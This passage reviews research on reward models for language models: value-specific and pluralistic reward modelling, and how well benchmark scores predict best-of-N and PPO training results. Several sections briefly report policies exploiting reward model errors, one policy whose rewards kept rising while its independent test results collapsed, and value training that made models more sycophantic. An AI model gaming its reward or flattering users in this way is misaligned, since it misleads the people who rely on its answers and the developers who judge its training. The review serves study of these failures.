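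A version trained and tested without any principles still scored 67.4%, so general quality predicts many of the rankings. The full model scored 14.5 points higher, and that gain is a better measure of principle-following than its total score. Its accuracy fell to 73.9% without written reasoning.

Yu and colleagues also tested RewardAnything on RM-Bench, whose hard comparisons pair a plain correct answer with a more elaborate wrong one. When both models were given a principle that put accuracy above length and presentation, RewardAnything got 84.4% of these comparisons right and the Skywork classifier got 52.6%.

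The wording of the principle makes a large difference. In a separate experiment on the hard comparisons, RewardAnything scored 82.5% when told to consider only accuracy and 81.6% when told to use length only as a tie-breaker. It did notably worse when told that length and accuracy mattered equally. Asking for answers that are "accurate and detailed" could work less well than asking vaguely for good ones, because the instruction didn't specify which quality took priority when the two conflicted. The most effective of these broader instructions included the rule that a correct short answer always beats an incorrect detailed one.

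## Comparison with reward models trained for a particular value or value system

Ghate and colleagues found with EVALUESTEER that describing a user's values in the prompt changes the choices of published classifiers only slightly. Developers can instead build the values into the reward model, either by training it on labels for one value or by setting how much each value counts. These models usually score higher than general ones on labels for their own value. It is much less clear whether they judge that value better, because in most comparisons the models also differ in base model, training data or the source of the labels.

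### A formal definition of a value system

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a list of values and a set of options. Each value has an alignment function, which gives every option a number for how well it serves that value. A person's value system is the ranking of the options that results from combining those numbers according to how much each value matters to that person. The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

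overall score = (weight 1 × score on value 1) + (weight 2 × score on value 2) + ...

For chatbot answers, UltraFeedback's four ratings can serve as the alignment functions. In the earlier example, answer A is rated 5 for helpfulness, 5 for instruction following, 3 for truthfulness and 2 for honesty, while answer B is rated 3, 4, 5 and 5 in the same order.

| Weights, in the same order | A | B | Preferred |
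|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 3.75 | 4.25 | B |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 | A |

Two people can therefore agree on every rating and still prefer different answers.

The weights given to different values need careful interpretation because their effect depends on the scores they multiply. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of a driver who cares about efficiency and sustainability. A short route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a highway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency counts twice as much, the totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the highway, so the driver takes the highway even though the city route is more efficient. The result also depends on the units. If the sustainability scores were half as large, at −1.0 and −0.6, the same weights would give −4.6 and −4.8, and the driver would take the city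 route. Reward models have the same problem when their scores for different values are on different scales.

A weighted sum also can't express a minimum standard, such as rejecting every answer with a truthfulness rating below 4 and ignoring differences above that. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that using weighted sums limits the value systems their method can represent.

Their definition separates learning what each value means from learning how much weight a person gives it. Someone who disagrees with a reward model's choice may object to either the meaning or the weight.

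### Llama 2's separate models for helpfulness and safety

The simplest approach is to train one reward model per value. Meta did this for Llama 2 in 2023, because helpfulness and safety can conflict and a single model might not perform well on both. Its annotators compared answers under separate guidelines for each value, producing more than a million comparisons. Both reward models started from versions of the chat model. Each was also trained on some data for the other value, with helpfulness data making up about 10% of the safety model's training data.

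The table shows pairwise accuracy on Meta's own test sets:

| Reward model | Helpfulness test | Safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Safety model | 56.2% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4 as judge | 58.6% | 58.1% |

Each model was more accurate than the other on its own test, but the helpfulness model led by 7.0 points and the safety model by only 1.7. On pairs in which annotators called one answer significantly better, the safety model had a larger lead on safety, at 94.3% to 89.9%, and the helpfulness model led on helpfulness by 80.7% to 64.6%. Specialising in safety therefore lowered accuracy on helpfulness considerably, while the helpfulness model lost little accuracy on safety, perhaps because its training mix included safety data.

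GPT-4, the general model in the comparison, did worse than the specialised model on each test. But it wasn't trained on the choices of Meta's annotators, so its lower scores don't show that it was worse at judging helpfulness or safety in general.

### ArmoRM's heads and gating layer

It takes less training to give one reward model several attribute heads. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) built ArmoRM by freezing an existing Bradley–Terry reward model with eight billion parameters and fitting a linear layer on eight datasets to predict 19 ratings from the model's internal state. Five of the heads predict UltraFeedback's overall score and its ratings on each of the four axes. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) uses these five as separate rewards when training a policy.

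ArmoRM's heads, including the one for honesty, take their input from a frozen general reward model, so they can only use information that model already represents. A model trained from the start on honesty labels might behave differently.

Most of the heads favoured long answers. To correct this, Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity head's score from each of the others:

adjusted score = original score − λ × verbosity score

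They choose λ separately for each head so that the adjusted scores have no rank correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. This removes the overall preference for length but may also remove some credit for detail that users want.

The gating layer's weights are never negative and add up to 1. Wang and colleagues trained this layer with the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs from ten datasets. In the formal definition's terms, the heads are alignment functions and the gating layer supplies their weights. But the weights depend on the prompt instead of the person. ArmoRM can therefore give safety more weight on a dangerous request than on a maths problem, but two users who ask the same question always get the same weights.

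ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it was built on. Its largest gains were on Chat Hard, from 65.1% to 76.8%, and on reasoning, from 86.4% to 97.3%. On the easy chat pairs, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 96.9%. The results don't show how much of the gain comes from having separate heads, because ArmoRM was also trained on additional data, and Wang and colleagues report no version with fixed weights for comparison.

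### Training on truthfulness alone

Truthfulness looks like a good candidate for a value-specific reward model because many of its labels are matters of fact. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models for truthfulness and then tested them for political bias in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*.

They used four sources of true and false statements: TruthfulQA, claims based on Wikipedia, science questions, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. For each source, they trained reward models of three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then tested the models on 13,855 pairs of political statements. GPT-3.5 had written a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement for each pair, matched in topic, style and length.

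Left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of source and model size. Larger models usually leaned further left. The lean was especially strong on labour unions, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty.

Political content in the training data can't explain much of this. Fulay and colleagues found such content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other sources, and removed it before training. They also tested whether wording could explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more negations, for example, a reward model might learn to penalise negations. The team trained a simple model that only looks at sequences of up to three words. Its lean matched that of the larger models for the machine-written facts, but not clearly for the other three sources.

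The cause is still unknown. The language models may have learned links between truth and political views during pretraining, which would fit the inherited preferences that Christian and colleagues found. The test may also contribute, since GPT-3.5 could have written the left-leaning statements more persuasively.

Three general reward models, including UltraRM, leaned left on the same test, so this bias isn't unique to models trained on truthfulness. Still, training on truthfulness didn't produce a politically neutral model, even though the labels had almost nothing to do with politics.

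Policies trained for one value show similar side effects. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) built training sets for 15 values, such as honesty, curiosity and humour, from pairs in UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets. They then used DPO to train chat models on each set. Whichever value they chose, the models used more humanlike language and became more validating and sycophantic, so training for honesty may also increase flattery.

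### Learning weights for groups of people

If people disagree mainly about priorities, a developer can keep one set of alignment functions and learn different weights for different people. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) do this for groups in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*. Each person judges which of two options better serves a given value and which option they prefer overall. From these comparisons, the method learns a shared alignment function for each value, several sets of weights, and which set fits each person best. The Bradley–Terry formula links the scores to people's choices. The team tested the method on real data about train journeys.

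Choosing the number of groups involves a tradeoff between representativeness and conciseness. Representativeness is the average share of people's choices that their group's weights reproduce. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree. Giving each person their own weights could make representativeness very high, but any two people with nearly identical priorities would bring conciseness close to 0. A helpfulness-first group and an equal-weights group would disagree about answers A and B, so that comparison would raise the conciseness score for keeping the two groups separate.

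In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extend the method to sequences of actions and train a separate policy for each group, so far only in simulated environments. Both versions assume that people largely agree on what each value means. That assumption is reasonable for the efficiency of a train journey but less so for chatbot answers, where people may disagree about whether a blunt reply is helpful.

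*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) applies a related idea to chatbots, with weights for each individual. The method first learns a set of basic reward functions from synthetic data, then estimates how much each one matters to a new user from 15 choices between answers. In a test, 28 volunteers preferred GPT-4o answers adapted to their own weights over the original answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Some of the adaptations may have appealed to nearly everyone, so showing volunteers answers adapted to somebody else would reveal how much of the gain came from personalisation.

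### Ensembles that match disagreement

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train an ensemble of reward models that reproduces how often people disagree, without using named values or groups. An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of its reward models that score one answer higher equals the share of people who prefer that answer.

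If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, then reward models with 60% of the total weight should score A higher. The calibration error is the squared difference between these two shares. A single reward model has all the weight and scores either A or B higher, so the share of weight favoring A is 1 or 0, and the lowest possible error on this pair is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16.

An ensemble doesn't have to be large to do better. Suppose a developer could draw k people at random and give each one a reward model that exactly matches their preferences. On a pair where a share p of all people prefer A, the expected squared error is

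p(1 − p) / k

With k reward models, the expected error is at most 1/(4k), so 25 models keep it at or below 0.01, however many people there are. Halpern and colleagues prove that an ensemble whose size grows in proportion to 1/error is always large enough to reach that error. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, so in practice they train reward models one at a time, each to correct the error that the earlier ones leave.

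The tests used four datasets with several labels per pair, including HelpSteer2. In many cases, two to four reward models together had a lower calibration error than any single model could reach by ranking answers. Using more than about six brought little further benefit.

The comparison slightly understates what a single model can do, because a Bradley–Terry model can also represent a 60–40 split, with a score gap of 0.41. But a policy trained on that model's scores will move towards the higher-scoring answer and away from what the other 40% want. With an ensemble, a developer can train one policy per reward model and let users choose between them.

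The reward models in such an ensemble aren't labelled with the values they represent. If half of the annotators prefer A to B and half prefer C to D, a developer can't tell from anonymous data whether these are the same people, so quite different ensembles can fit the data equally well. The developer therefore can't assume that one of the models represents people who put honesty first.

### A direct comparison on 500 pairs

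The closest published test of general against value-specific scoring is *Helpful or Safe?*, from a workshop at the 2026 ICML conference. It took 500 random pairs from UltraFeedback and measured how often three scorers preferred the answer that the binarized label marks as chosen:

| Scorer | Agreement with the label |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM, default score | 74.6% |
| ArmoRM, safety head | 45.2% |

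The paper concludes that the labels reflect a particular tradeoff between helpfulness and safety, because two general scorers largely reproduce them and a safety scorer does not. That may be right, but other explanations could also fit these figures.

ArmoRM learned from UltraFeedback's ratings, so its default score is not independent evidence. According to the paper, the Skywork model did not train on UltraFeedback, though outsiders can't confirm this. The Skywork model's agreement is almost as high as ArmoRM's, so prior exposure to UltraFeedback probably explains little of the result.

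The safety head is a bigger problem. It was trained on BeaverTails, a safety dataset, while most UltraFeedback prompts are ordinary requests to which both answers are safe. The head still scores the two answers differently, for reasons that may have nothing to do with safety. For example, a slight preference for shorter answers would be enough to push its agreement with UltraFeedback's labels below 50%, because those labels tend to favour detail.

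If the safety head opposed the label on every pair where helpfulness and safety really conflict, and picked at random on the rest, such conflicts would have to occur in nearly 10% of the pairs to bring agreement down to 45.2%. That seems high for a dataset that was not designed around safety. The margin of error is also about 4.4 points, so the true agreement could be just under 50%, which would mean that the head's preferences are almost unrelated to the labels.

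A better test of the paper's conclusion would use pairs of answers of similar length, where one is clearly safer and the other more helpful. It could also include ArmoRM's honesty and truthfulness heads, to see whether their scores conflict with the labels too.

### Partial comparisons on UltraFeedback's axes

No published study appears to compare general and value-trained reward models on all four UltraFeedback axes. A benchmark used in *CoPL* (2025) has a suitable design. It has four groups of simulated users, each group judging answers on one axis, and contains no pairs on which all the groups agree. But it is meant to test how well a personalised reward model infers a user's preferences from their choices. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) does roughly the reverse, using eight published reward models as simulated users who judge UltraFeedback answers.

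Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, cover every axis except instruction following. They trained reward models for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness on UltraFeedback and used each one to guide a chat model. At every step, the chat model wrote five possible continuations, and the system kept the one with the highest reward. Trained reward models also scored the finished answers, with these results:

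| Reward model used as guide | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.575 | 0.304 | 0.190 |
| Helpfulness | 0.671 | 0.405 | 0.279 |
| Honesty | 0.645 | 0.469 | 0.338 |
| Truthfulness | 0.635 | 0.439 | 0.330 |

Each reward model used as a guide improved all three scores, which is unsurprising because the axes overlap so much. The helpfulness model improved helpfulness the most, and the honesty model improved honesty the most. But the honesty model also improved truthfulness slightly more than the truthfulness model did, even though the same reward models probably did both the guiding and the scoring, which would have given the truthfulness model an advantage.

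Shen and colleagues also trained one reward model on seven objectives at once, including maths and tutoring. It beat the unguided chat model on every objective but never beat the best specialised model. This suggests that specialising helps, although the combined model probably saw less data on each value. It learned from 168,514 labelled examples in total, while the team took 50,800 to 59,200 pairs for each axis from UltraFeedback.

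Reward models trained for the same value can also disagree. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) used published reward models to rank thousands of language models by helpfulness or honesty, then reweighted the questions in ordinary benchmarks to predict each ranking. Among language models with at least 70 billion parameters, the predictions correlated at 0.71 with ArmoRM's helpfulness ranking but only 0.33 with the ranking from a helpfulness model based on GPT-2, so the two helpfulness rankings must differ. The correlation for ArmoRM's honesty ranking was also 0.71, so its helpfulness and honesty heads may rank language models in much the same way.

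### Why specialised models win on their own labels

Testing on labels for one value favours a reward model that was trained on the same kind of label. In the UltraFeedback data that Shen and colleagues used, the helpfulness and honesty labels disagree in 24.2% of samples. A reward model that had learned the helpfulness labels perfectly would therefore match only about 76% of the honesty labels, 24 points below a perfect honesty model.

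In a more extreme case, Arora and colleagues used a language model to identify 31,483 pairs in which exactly one answer expressed honesty. That answer was the chosen one in only 14,286 pairs (45%) in the original datasets, so the team reversed the labels of the others to create a training set for honesty. A general reward model that reproduced the original labels perfectly would therefore score 45% on the honesty labels, below chance. Honesty here means honesty visible in the wording, whereas UltraFeedback's definition combines correctness and calibration, so two reward models "for honesty" could have learned quite different things.

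If GPT-4 labelled both the training and the test pairs, a specialised model also gains from having learned GPT-4's habits.

On three public sets of human preferences, Meta's helpfulness model beat a version of UltraRM trained only on UltraFeedback by 5 to 12 points, according to figures that Cui and colleagues collected. This is almost no evidence about whether it helps to train for helpfulness specifically, because the models differed in several other ways. Meta's model had 70 billion parameters, while UltraRM had 13 billion. Meta also had far more human comparisons, and its training data drew on the same three public sources as the tests.

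A fair test would use the same base model, prompts, answers, number of pairs and labeller, and change only the rating that decides which answer is chosen. With UltraFeedback, this would mean training five reward models, one on each of its four axes and one on their mean, and testing each model on every axis. Because the axes overlap, the test should report results separately for pairs on which they disagree. Human labels for the same test pairs would show whether a specialised model's lead depends on how GPT-4 rates answers.

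Developers who just want the best available judge of honesty can usefully compare reward models even if they were trained on very different amounts of data. A general reward model trained on 26 million pairs might judge honesty better than a specialised one trained on 50,000, simply because it is more capable. Developers could test both on the same human-labelled honesty pairs, along with an LLM judge instructed to consider only honesty, which needs no extra training.

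## Whether benchmark scores predict how a reward model performs in use

A benchmark score is a good guide to how well a reward model picks the best of several finished answers, but a much weaker guide to how good a language model becomes when developers train it with that reward model. A very low score is a useful warning for both uses, but some of the highest-scoring reward models have given poor training results.

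### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling closely resembles the benchmark test, since the reward model ranks a fixed set of answers and only the top one counts. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way. The chat model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven common tests of language models, which cover maths, code, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and open-ended chat. Each reward model chose one answer per prompt, and the team graded the chosen answers as if they were the chat model's only answers.

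The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on the seven tasks. Scores in the Factuality domain best predicted the results, and scores in the Math domain were especially good at predicting results on maths and coding tasks. The benchmark was worse at predicting results on IFEval, which tests checkable constraints, and PopQA, which tests factual recall. Results on those two tasks were also less closely related to results on the other five, so no general score could have predicted them very well.

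The 0.87 applies to a fairly weak chat model. With stronger models, so many of the 16 answers were correct that the choice of reward model mattered less, and the correlations between the seven tasks disappeared.

Wen and colleagues ran a similar test for instruction following, with 300 new instructions from users of a chat platform and eight answers to each. People checked which constraints every answer met. Fifteen judges, three of them dedicated reward models, then each picked a best answer without a checklist:

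| Judge | Constraints met by the chosen answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 85.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 85.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 80.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.6% |

The last model ranked answers no better than chance on IF-RewardBench, so 79.6% is probably close to what picking at random would score. If so, using the Skywork model to choose among eight answers raised the score by only about two points, and using the best judge raised it by about six.

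Wen and colleagues report that IF-RewardBench predicted these results better than earlier instruction-following benchmarks. On their published scores, the correlation is about 0.95 for IF-RewardBench and 0.84 for the instruction-following domain of RewardBench 2. RewardBench 2 is still informative, though it overrates the Skywork model. Zhou and colleagues report a positive correlation between RMB, which tests lists of answers as well as pairs, and performance on alignment tasks.

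These experiments used 8 or 16 answers per prompt (N). A larger N makes the set more likely to include a good answer, but also a bad one that the reward model overrates. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) notes that answer quality can fall when N is too large.

### Seventeen training runs

Malik and colleagues also used 17 of their own reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. A version that Ai2 had trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. The team reports the best checkpoint from each PPO run.

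| Reward models | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, matching prompts, decent scores | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on a Tulu model, matching prompts, poor scores | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on a Tulu model, trained only on Skywork's data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

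In the first row, benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points, but the results after training differ by little more than one. The reward model that scored 49.8 produced a policy as good as those from models that scored above 64. Reporting the best checkpoint may have narrowed the differences in results after training, since it hides any later decline.

The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16 sampling. Yet they improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 points or more for every model in the first row. The gap remained when the team changed the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting version.

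A single correlation would hide this pattern. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and results after PPO is about 0.72 across all 17 runs, but about −0.72 without the three poor models. The positive correlation mostly reflects how bad the worst reward model was, and the negative one reflects the team's decision to include five mismatched models with high scores, so neither would necessarily hold for a different selection of models.

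The same thing happened with other benchmarks. All five mismatched models scored higher on the original RewardBench than any model in the first row, and the two groups had similar accuracy on PPE's user votes.

### Why a reward model's lineage might matter

Malik and colleagues use "lineage" to mean the series of training stages that produced a model. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both started as the same pretrained Llama model, and different teams then trained them to follow instructions. Even this difference was enough to hurt the results, but reward models built on a later Tulu model, which descends from Tulu 3 8B SFT, worked well.

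Some of the runs allow a fairly clean comparison, because their reward models had the same learning rate and a single pass through the data:

| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 58.9 and 60.0 | 60.3 and 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 56.4 |

Changing the data lowered the result by one or two points, and changing the underlying model lowered it by three or four. The exact size of these drops is uncertain because there were so few runs.

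The effect of the data is easier to explain. The PPO prompts came from the Tulu preference data, which also contains answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT. So a reward model trained on that data, unlike one trained only on Skywork's data, had already learned from labelled answers by the policy it would later score.

The effect of lineage is harder to explain, but it may arise because reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on. In the team's test with 977 prompts and answers from eight language models, Llama-based reward models ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did, and Tulu-based models did the same for Tulu's. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy towards Llama's style without improving its answers.

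Poor judgment of Tulu's answers at the start of training is a less likely cause, at least on the tasks in the best-of-16 test. Tulu 3 8B SFT also wrote the answers in that test, and the Llama-based reward models chose among them better than any others did. But during PPO, a policy can gradually move towards kinds of answer it would rarely have produced at first, and a reward model that was accurate at the start may make more errors on these. Malik and colleagues did not test either explanation.

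RewardBench 2 advises developers who use PPO to train their own reward model from the policy's lineage, using the preference data and training settings of a high-scoring reward model, instead of downloading the finished checkpoint. This requires much of the effort that off-the-shelf reward models save, although developers who use public preference data would still not have to pay for human labels.

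The experiment doesn't rule out using a published reward model for training. It used one policy and left out reward models with a different tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), because they are complicated to combine with the policy. The Amazon team's gains in creative writing came from an off-the-shelf Skywork model.

### Accurate reward models that train slowly

Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that this can make training slow even if the reward model ranks every answer correctly. The quantity that matters is reward variance, which they calculate over the answers the policy is likely to write:

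reward variance = average of (score − average score)²

Suppose a policy writes four answers to a prompt, A to D, with equal probability, and A is the best and D the worst. Two invented reward models score them as follows:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 83% |
| Reward variance | 0.0005 | 0.065 |

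Model Y puts B and C in the wrong order, so it would do worse on a benchmark. But in the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number for each answer, the first training step changes that number in proportion to

probability of the answer × (score − average score)

For answer A, this is 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.0075 with Model X and 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.1 with Model Y. Model Y therefore pushes the policy towards the best answer about 13 times as strongly. In best-of-N sampling, the size of the gap makes no difference, and Model X would be the better choice. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method.

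Their main theorem gives a minimum training time for raising the policy's average reward by a set amount. Other things being equal, that minimum is proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so it rises as the variance falls. Model X's variance is 1/130 of Model Y's, so its minimum is about five times as long.

A developer could solve the problem in this example by multiplying all of Model X's scores by 13, and Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale for the same reason. Rescaling helps less when a reward model separates good and bad answers well in general but gives nearly equal scores to the answers a particular policy writes. Variance therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Razin and colleagues prove that one reward model can be better for some starting policies and worse for others. This is compatible with the lineage effect, though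 Malik and colleagues did not measure variance.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM's scores as the true quality of an answer and trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with different reward models. One was a version of ArmoRM with its scores moved closer together. It kept every ranking, so it was perfectly accurate, but it raised true quality much more slowly than several less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, one imperfect reward model raised true quality more than ArmoRM itself did. With longer training, the imperfect models' gains levelled off sooner, and true quality could start to fall as the language model exploited their errors.

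After one pass, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because it depends partly on the compressed model, which the team built to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

In the experiment, accuracy also depended on the source of the test answers. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback's answers got 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs right, but only 58.7% of pairs that the policy itself had written. One trained only on the policy's answers got 63.0% and 66.0% right, respectively. The first would score higher on a public benchmark, which uses other models' answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like the first gave poor training results and tended to lead the policy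 to exploit their errors.

High variance in a reward model's scores isn't enough either. Among four published reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest score variance for every policy tested, and its scores rose the most when policies were optimized against it. But true quality rose less than those scores because the model was too inaccurate. Which of the four models worked best depended on the policy.

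### Other training experiments

Doubts about leaderboards go back to 2024, when Frick and colleagues used human votes to test nine leading reward models. Each reward model scored 16 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the team paired the top answer with a randomly chosen lower-ranked one, and they used each reward model's pairs to train a model with DPO. They then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes.

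The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an Arena score of 1178. The best of the nine versions trained further with reward models reached 1216, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons with the original. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original, including the two trained with Skywork reward models and the one trained with NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron. The reward models' RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores of the models they were used to train.

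Accuracy on PPE's user votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. Skill at ranking whole chat models predicted almost nothing. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model had shown this skill despite its low accuracy on individual votes. A reward model's results on its weakest types of prompt were more informative than its average, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weakness. But nine reward models and one policy are a small sample, and the PPE votes and the final test came from the same website. The experiment used DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers, so the results may not apply to PPO.

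Later work mostly supports the view that leaderboard scores alone aren't enough to choose a reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used reward models of several sizes to train a seven-billion-parameter policy. RewardBench scores tracked reward model quality overall, but a higher score didn't always lead to better results on ArenaHard, a test of difficult user requests. Training with the 7B reward model mainly made the policy's answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with the 72B model. The 72B model also gave the best style-adjusted ArenaHard results.

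*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks that test whether a reward model adapts to individual users. Even for the best benchmark, the rank correlation between its scores and results in use was only 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for PPO. These correlations appear to come from ranking only six reward models, so they are weak evidence for or against its predictive value. The same benchmark did much better on a measure that gives more weight to the top-ranked models.

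In 2026, the clearest case of benchmark scores failing to predict performance in use involved two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used each to train the same Qwen3-8B policy. The two reward models had almost identical accuracy on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 (87.9% and 88.5% of pairs). The policy kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B, but with RRM-32B the policy's rewards kept rising while its results on independent tests collapsed.

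Lai and colleagues trace the difference to the reasons that the reward models give. In one invented example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. A reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. The team therefore measured how often a model reaches the right verdict for a sound reason:

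fidelity = accuracy × share of correct verdicts with sound reasons

Across the reward models tested, fidelity correlated with results after training at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy. On HelpSteer3, fidelity was 31% for RRM-32B (0.747 × 0.410) and 44% for Qwen3-14B (0.741 × 0.600). Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the models' reasons matched them.

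The low correlations for accuracy seem to depend heavily on RRM-32B's collapse. For the other six reward models, the published scores give correlations of about 0.65 to 0.8 for accuracy and 0.8 to 0.9 for fidelity. Accuracy was therefore fairly informative for most of the models but didn't predict RRM-32B's collapse. Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same model family as the policy, which may have contributed to the results. The method doesn't work for classifiers, which give no reasons to check.

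### Predicting single dimensions

Most of these correlations are for average results, so they are weak evidence of whether a score on one dimension predicts behaviour on that dimension. Wang and colleagues came closest to testing this with MRMBench, their benchmark that probes internal representations. They trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs, used each one for PPO, and compared the resulting policies' answers separately on each preference dimension. The correlation between probe score and win rate was above 0.8 for every dimension. However, the reward models differed mainly in the amount of training data and the size of the underlying language model. Either factor could improve all the dimensions together, so the result doesn't show that a helpfulness score predicts helpfulness better than a correctness score would.

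Training with a reward model can improve a policy on one dimension and make it worse on another. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, all six policies with full results improved on WildBench, a test of realistic user requests, but only one improved on IFBench, a test of precise instruction following. With one reward model, the WildBench score rose from 72.8 to 89.2 while the IFBench score fell from 32.0 to 26.9.

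The evidence is most limited for honesty. These experiments mostly measure correct answers, satisfied constraints or overall preference, rather than whether a policy's confidence matches its accuracy. The strong result for RewardBench 2's Factuality domain concerns truthfulness, but factual recall was among the tasks that the benchmark as a whole predicted less well.

RewardBench 2 scores are of little use for predicting honesty, since they barely reflect a penalty for hedging. Direct tests of hedging might do better, but Leng and colleagues and Lamparth and colleagues report conflicting results on confidence after training, so the predictive value of such tests is unclear. The evidence is somewhat better for sycophancy, where reward gaps predicted the effect of best-of-N sampling.

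A direct test would be to train the same policy with each of several reward models that penalise hedging to different degrees, then compare how well the resulting policies' confidence matches their accuracy. A best-of-N version would need no training and could show, with fairly little compute, whether the penalty affects which answers users see.
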